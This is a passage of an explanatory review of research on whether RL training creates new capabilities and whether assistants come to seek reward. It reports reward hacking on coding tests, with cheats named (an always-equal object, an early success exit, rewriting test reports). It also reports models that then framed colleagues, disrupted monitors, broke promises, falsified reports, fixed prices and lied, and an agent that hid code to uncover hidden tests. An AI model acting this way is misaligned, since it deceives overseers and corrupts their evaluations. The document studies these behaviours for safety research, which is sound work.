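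Written this way, both kinds of training start from the reference model's probabilities and adjust them, so we can't tell from the method alone whether training created new behaviour. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can teach behaviour that the base model never produced, while RLVR can simply make a rare success common. Li and Liu recommend comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on correct answers selected by a checker, because both methods then have access to the same successes and any difference can be attributed to reinforcement learning itself.

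One account describes a base model's possible behaviours as a landscape. Behaviours the model produces readily lie in basins, while those in the tails appear only after many samples. Others lie behind barriers, because reaching them takes a series of unlikely steps. Some may have zero probability under the base model, though this is rare in language models.

The twenty-step task lies behind a barrier, so the formula for the best policy poorly predicts what training will do. With a reward of 1 for success, the best policy completes the task more than half the time once $\beta$ falls below about 0.022, and many RLVR runs use a smaller value or none. But a run that starts with one success in $10^{20}$ attempts would never find that policy by ordinary sampling. Li and Liu say that crossing a barrier requires changing how the model generates its attempts, for example with search, rewards for useful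 intermediate steps, or tools. They accept that reinforcement learning can help create a capability, but they attribute the capability to the whole system.

Li and Liu's definition fits the twenty-step example well, but it doesn't provide a test that everyone must accept. They acknowledge that accessible support has no single correct measurement and depends on the model, the sampling method, the grader and the budget. A researcher who samples 64 attempts may report a new capability where one who samples 100,000 reports elicitation. Stating the budget at least makes it clear what they disagree about.

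### Measuring the parts before training

Qu argues that we can't say whether RL creates new capabilities until we know what the base model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* proposes two measurements to take before training. One is how often the model produces a complete solution, estimated with pass@k at the largest practical $k$. The other is whether it can perform each component skill when a prompt supplies the correct intermediate result and names the operation. The score for component skills is the success rate on the weakest of them, because one unreliable step can block the whole solution.

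If a model has the skills and sometimes finds complete solutions, Qu expects reinforcement learning to amplify those solutions, with most of the gain at small $k$. If the model has the skills but rarely or never combines them, the task is composition-limited, and training may produce solutions that the base model practically never found. If the model lacks a skill, the task is acquisition-limited, and developers probably first need to teach that skill with further text or examples.

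For the twenty-step task, the answer depends on why the model fails. If it performs each operation almost perfectly when told which one to do, but chooses the right one only 10% of the time by itself, it has a composition problem. If it fails even with full instructions, it can't perform the operations reliably. Researchers can also give the model the first part of a correct solution and see whether it finishes. With 18 of the 20 steps done, the model in the example would finish 1% of the time instead of once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

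Qu tested the scheme on a small artificial task that uses two operations on a string of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, applying G and then F turns 48213 into 78213 and then 82137. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and a program checked every intermediate result.

Qu trained versions of three small models on F alone or on F and G separately, and gave some of them 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All of them then went through the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of 150 new problems solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

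| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

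The models that learned F and G separately performed both operations perfectly but never solved a combined problem before reinforcement learning, and two of them never learned to. Having both skills was not enough, because training had no successful attempt to reward. A hundred examples gave each of these models some successes, and reinforcement learning then greatly increased the range of problems they could solve within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make known answers reliable, which goes against the idea that RLVR can only lower or preserve pass@k.

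Gemma is the most revealing case. It solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it solved half of them. According to the training logs, before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, possibly with as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. It is therefore accurate to say that reinforcement learning created a capability from nothing, judging by the test problems alone, and also that it found an extremely rare behaviour in the training problems and spread it to problems where nobody had seen it before.

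Qu's task follows an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine two functions it had learned separately, and that this ability carried over to new settings. The failures in Qu's experiment suggest that such results depend on the model succeeding occasionally early on.

The measure of component skills did less well. Models that had learned only F and then seen 300 combinations still failed almost every test of G alone, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu concedes that the experiment doesn't show that testing component skills predicts anything that pass@k doesn't. The tasks are also far simpler than real mathematics or programming, where a problem may have many solutions and no obvious list of component skills.

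Applying either proposal to a frontier model would require samples from its base model, which outsiders generally can't get. In 2026, frontier models produced results on open mathematical problems, which look like strong candidates for new capabilities. But without the base models, nobody outside the companies can say how much pretraining, reinforcement learning, and the search and tools used during solving each contributed to those results. The small-model experiments can't answer this either, because their base models started with much less knowledge and their training runs were far shorter.

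## Whether the trained assistant pursues goals or reward

A model can learn new skills without gaining a new goal, so the evidence about capability doesn't show what a trained assistant pursues. It might pursue a high score for its own sake, or it might only have learned habits that earned high scores during training.

### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward instils habits in an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward, not merely if it earns a lot of reward. A robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin would be a reward optimiser if, given the chance, it would press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor.

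When the trainer presses the button, the training algorithm makes the robot's recent decisions more likely in similar situations. Those decisions came from computations about rubbish and bins, so the algorithm strengthens computations of that kind. The robot wasn't working out how to get reward, so there was no reward-seeking to strengthen. It could in principle stumble on reward-seeking early in training. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room could equally come to put rubbish away for the sake of blue walls, which nobody expects.

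Once the robot understands what the button does, the robot has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button and then put away less rubbish.

Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that likes red objects scores as well as one that likes reward. Doomimir's example of evolution also supports Turner's argument, because it shows that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it.

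Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. The algorithms they cover spread the value of a distant reward back to every situation from which the agent could reach it. An agent trained this way would cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. Turner thinks these theorems don't apply to real agents, because they assume the agent tries every possible action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

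Turner's argument is weakest for language models, and he wrote at the time that he hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained model. The robot starts training with no information about reward. A language model's pretraining text covers reinforcement learning, graders and test suites, so the model may reason about its grader in its first episode. If that attempt scores well, training strengthens this reasoning along with the rest of what the model did. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model that values the reward signal above all.

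### When thinking about the grader pays

Turner also concedes that training on a wide range of tasks may favour reward-seeking. Skill at mazes earns reward only in mazes, whereas working out what the grader rewards also helps with other tasks, such as writing sonnets. But doing each task as instructed is an equally general strategy, and it earns the same reward as long as the grader is accurate.

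When a grader makes mistakes, a model that pursues reward can score higher than one that does what the user asked. Suppose a program marks 1,000 coding tasks, and on 20 of them faulty tests reject every honest solution but accept a cheat. A perfectly skilled model that does what the user asked passes 980 tasks, while one that aims to pass the tests passes all 1,000, so training slightly favours the second. How much this matters depends on how often graders are wrong and whether the model detects the errors.

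*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion of Turner's essay, reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. An agent that plans by predicting its future reward much more clearly aims at reward. RLHF and RLVR mostly use methods like PPO, so Turner's argument applies to their algorithms, though it assumes a different starting point for training.

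A model could also aim at something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model that optimises only for the return on its current action, rather than on the whole episode. It would usually behave like a reward-seeker and be equally useful, but this narrower aim might make it less likely to try to take power from people.

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains an assistant's aims by treating it as a character. On this account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate a huge range of personas, because predicting the text of a novel or a forum argument requires modelling the people in it. Post-training then refines one persona, called the Assistant. If so, we can predict what an AI assistant will do mostly from what this character is like.

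On this account, training a model on a response should make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple coding tasks. The model then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Somebody who secretly puts flaws in other people's code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious in general, since a decent person might agree to such a request. In a related experiment, a model that learned to use old-fashioned bird names also claimed that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

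Assistants also do things that suit characters from text but seem useless for earning reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, refers to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, while running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. This suggests that a model prompted to fill in a goal may take one from its training text. It doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had supplied that idea.

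Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature that strongly controls this sort of general malice and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The direction in a model's activity that marks it as an assistant already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. One comparison found that less than 1% of a post-trained model's features were new. But Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

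All this supports the optimists' claim that training strengthens and weakens dispositions the model already had. But the resulting character can still pursue a goal ruthlessly, even if it doesn't care about reward. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise a business's profits, it fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers and others during negotiations.

### Whether anything else has goals

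Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only part of the system that has goals. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to achieve them, as the shoggoth drawing suggests. At the other, the network only runs a simulation and, like the laws of physics, has no goals of its own.

They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, the mechanism could learn to select whichever character holds a user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted to. Rewarding users' approval could plausibly make the system seek approval in the same way, so showing that the Assistant is sincere wouldn't rule this out.

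One experiment counts against the idea that a trained model only predicts text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose its task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Although Claude was completing the user's message rather than replying to it, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model gave each result about half the time. The Assistant's preferences may have affected the rest of the model's output, or the network itself may have acquired them.

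Agency outside the persona might grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. Networks that learn chess only by playing themselves pursue victory without imitating anyone, so reinforcement learning can create an agent from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger training runs would give it more opportunity to do so in language models, but they are unsure how quickly this would happen. Although post-training grew a lot in 2025, they had no sense that their account had become a worse guide to assistants, but they had not measured this.

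### Planning and ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic about systems that get their abilities from reinforcement learning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means AI that could invent new sciences or run innovative companies for years without help. Random actions would never achieve this, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations of how the AI finds the right actions work in practice.

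One explanation is that the AI pursues certain outcomes by searching for actions that bring them about, as reinforcement learning agents and planning algorithms do. Byrnes expects such a system to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it, because it searches for any means available. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He cites researchers' long experience with agents that exploited any loophole in their objectives.

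The other explanation is that the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does it. Since most people are not ruthless, an AI that imitates them won't be either. Byrnes largely exempts today's language models because he thinks they still get nearly all their abilities from imitation.

Byrnes doesn't expect the exemption to last. He asks us to imagine millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People invented writing, mathematics and industry with no outside help. To match them, the models would have to keep updating their weights with new knowledge, and they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection would have to be based on results, and that after enough updates its effect would outweigh everything the models had learned from imitating people. If language models can't match what people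 did, he expects developers to build another kind of AI that can.

Readers raised several objections:

- **People plan too, and most are not ruthless.** Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI.
- **Developers could keep training the model's character as it learns.** One commenter thought it more likely than not that this would keep models nice. Byrnes doubts that it would survive unlimited learning, in which an objective function decides what the model keeps.
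- **Deceiving people is hard work, and a deceiver who gets caught loses out.** The commenter thought that training which reliably detected bad intentions could favour sincerity, as human social life did. Byrnes thinks a capable AI could easily keep track of two stories, just as a viewer can discuss both a drama's plot and its actors.
- **There may be more than two explanations.** Byrnes grants that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He knows of no other approach that would.

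In his reply about social instincts, Byrnes accepts that planning and kindness can go together, so his argument depends on whether developers can combine them. It is also mostly about systems that don't exist yet. He says he would definitely be confused by a model that got its abilities from RLVR alone, starting from random weights, and was not ruthless. He would probably also be confused by a harmless model whose training had turned its written reasoning into gibberish. Developers are unlikely to build the first kind of model, so better evidence may come from watching one model as its reinforcement learning goes on.

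### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) aimed to distinguish reward-seeking from habit. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, changed what models believed about the reward by fine-tuning them on invented documents rather than telling them in a prompt.

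The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of articles, memos and transcripts, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe the preferences but never how AI models respond to them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

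Write $R_1$ for the share of programs that use single quotes when the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ for the share when the leadership prefers them. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model follows the grader rather than the user. The two preferences must conflict because, in early trials, models that learned what one party liked often inferred that everyone else liked it too, so following the grader could have been a way to please users.

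The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right target in nearly every test. The exceptions involved the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four kinds of task, possibly because the original gpt-oss-120b also did.

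They then tested four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often, whether it conflicted with users, the leadership or an invented European law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend towards the grader was clear on short programming tasks and in a test of promise-keeping, but mixed on two other kinds of task.

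The promise-keeping test had higher stakes than the quotation-mark test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. This time the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing, rather than honesty, therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report showed a similar pattern.

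The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed mainly when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. That belief wouldn't have had such a strong effect if the model just had a habit of finishing tasks by any means, so this is good evidence that it used its beliefs about the grader to decide what to do.

This evidence is not enough to show that a model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The model that broke its promise still did the task, and nobody offered it reward for leaving the task undone. Højmark and colleagues don't try to determine whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The versions of o3 they tested had received no safety training, so the results may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released.

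Højmark and colleagues also report evidence from Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of attention to a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. These models apparently represent their graders and use that representation, whereas the robot in Turner's example had no reason to do either.

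### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also change a model in ways that earn no reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model how to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through further training on documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

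Outsiders couldn't check this on Claude, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The experiment used programming problems with three known cheats. The model could submit an object that counts as equal to any answer, stop the program with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to show a pass. Passing the tests counted four times as much towards the reward as putting the reasoning in the right format.

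The prompted models read a description of the cheats and an instruction not to use them, but most learned to cheat anyway. The table shows how often models misbehaved afterwards in some of the worst prompted runs, and in every run where a model learned to cheat from documents alone.

| Source of the cheats | Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
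| Prompt | Olmo, 7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompt | Olmo, 32 billion | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Documents | Olmo, 7 billion, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo, 7 billion, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents | Olmo, 32 billion, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Documents | Olmo, 32 billion, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The open models support Anthropic's finding only in part. The spread was real but uneven, and in the worst run the test about framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the average. A comparison model with 7 billion parameters, trained the same way but with the cheats disabled, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the rate before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model.

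With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the cheat and misbehaved more in other tests. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the model with the penalty had memorised the cheat and needed less reasoning to use it. If the effect holds more widely, keeping a model close to its starting point could make its cheating harder to notice, even if it also limits how far the misbehaviour spreads.

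A wish for reward doesn't easily explain why a model would frame a colleague, since training never rewarded it for that. The persona account explains it better. A model that cheats after being told not to is acting like a dishonest person, so rewarding the cheating makes it more like one. The account also suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, where developers tell the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

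Anthropic's researchers found that inoculation prompting helped. But when Golechha and colleagues tried it, the prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour, as a reader of their work noticed. Someone who replied to the reader agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. Developers can also fix their tests so that cheating isn't rewarded, which avoids the problem if they find every loophole.

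Learning to cheat may also make a model more sensitive to its grader. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. In one test of coding style, its behaviour shifted 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The same sort of training can apparently produce both a dishonest character and sensitivity to the grader, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

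### Cheating by recent agents

According to Højmark and colleagues, when METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR's June 2026 measurements of the model varied several-fold depending on how it scored the cheating. So cheating now makes it hard to tell how capable a model is, as well as what it pursues.

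In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had misbehaved during a test. It judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

Neither case shows why the models behaved as they did. Turner argues that hard-coding the answers to a test shows only that a model has found an unintended way to pass. The model may have a habit of cutting corners, or it may take passing to be the task. An agent might study a scorer to get a high score, or to find out what counts as success when its instructions are vague. Even an agent that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. To learn more, researchers would need to change what the agents believed about the scorer, as Højmark and colleagues did.

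### What this means for preference training

These cases all involve models that had reinforcement learning on tasks, and nobody has isolated what preference training contributed. Both studies of spreading misbehaviour trained models on coding tasks. Most of the tests of o3 also involved coding, though the one about falsifying a regulatory report suggests the trend extends beyond coding. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may think about what earns reward mainly when it is in conversation, while a model trained on code may do so mainly when it writes code.

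Preference training gives a model fewer chances to learn about its grader than training on coding tasks does. A coding agent may be able to open the file that contains its tests, but a model that suggests career ideas has no such file. Its training episodes are also short, and a flattering reply is much simpler than a plan to defeat a test suite. The sycophantic GPT-4o could have flattered people from habit alone.

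But there is also reason to expect preference training to encourage approval-seeking. A model rewarded for correctly adding up the primes below 20 can earn that reward by thinking only about arithmetic, because the answer is 77 whatever the grader likes. In preference training, the reward depends on what people like, so understanding the raters can help with every prompt. A model may use that understanding to serve people or to win their approval, and both earn the same reward until the raters make a mistake.

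Developers also use preference training as one remedy after training on tasks. If it makes a model care about honesty, it could undo some of the damage. But a reward-seeking model might learn only that graders reward honesty in conversations like those used in the training. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by Schoen and colleagues in which training against bad behaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

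A controlled experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could start with one SFT model and train one copy against a reward model, another on checkable tasks and a third with more SFT on highly rated replies. They could then use documents to convince every copy that raters now prefer blunt answers while users still want warm ones. If only the copy trained against the reward model became blunt, preference training would have taught it to follow the raters at the users' expense. If all the copies stayed warm, that would be good evidence that preference training had taught the model a warm manner rather than a goal of winning raters' approval.
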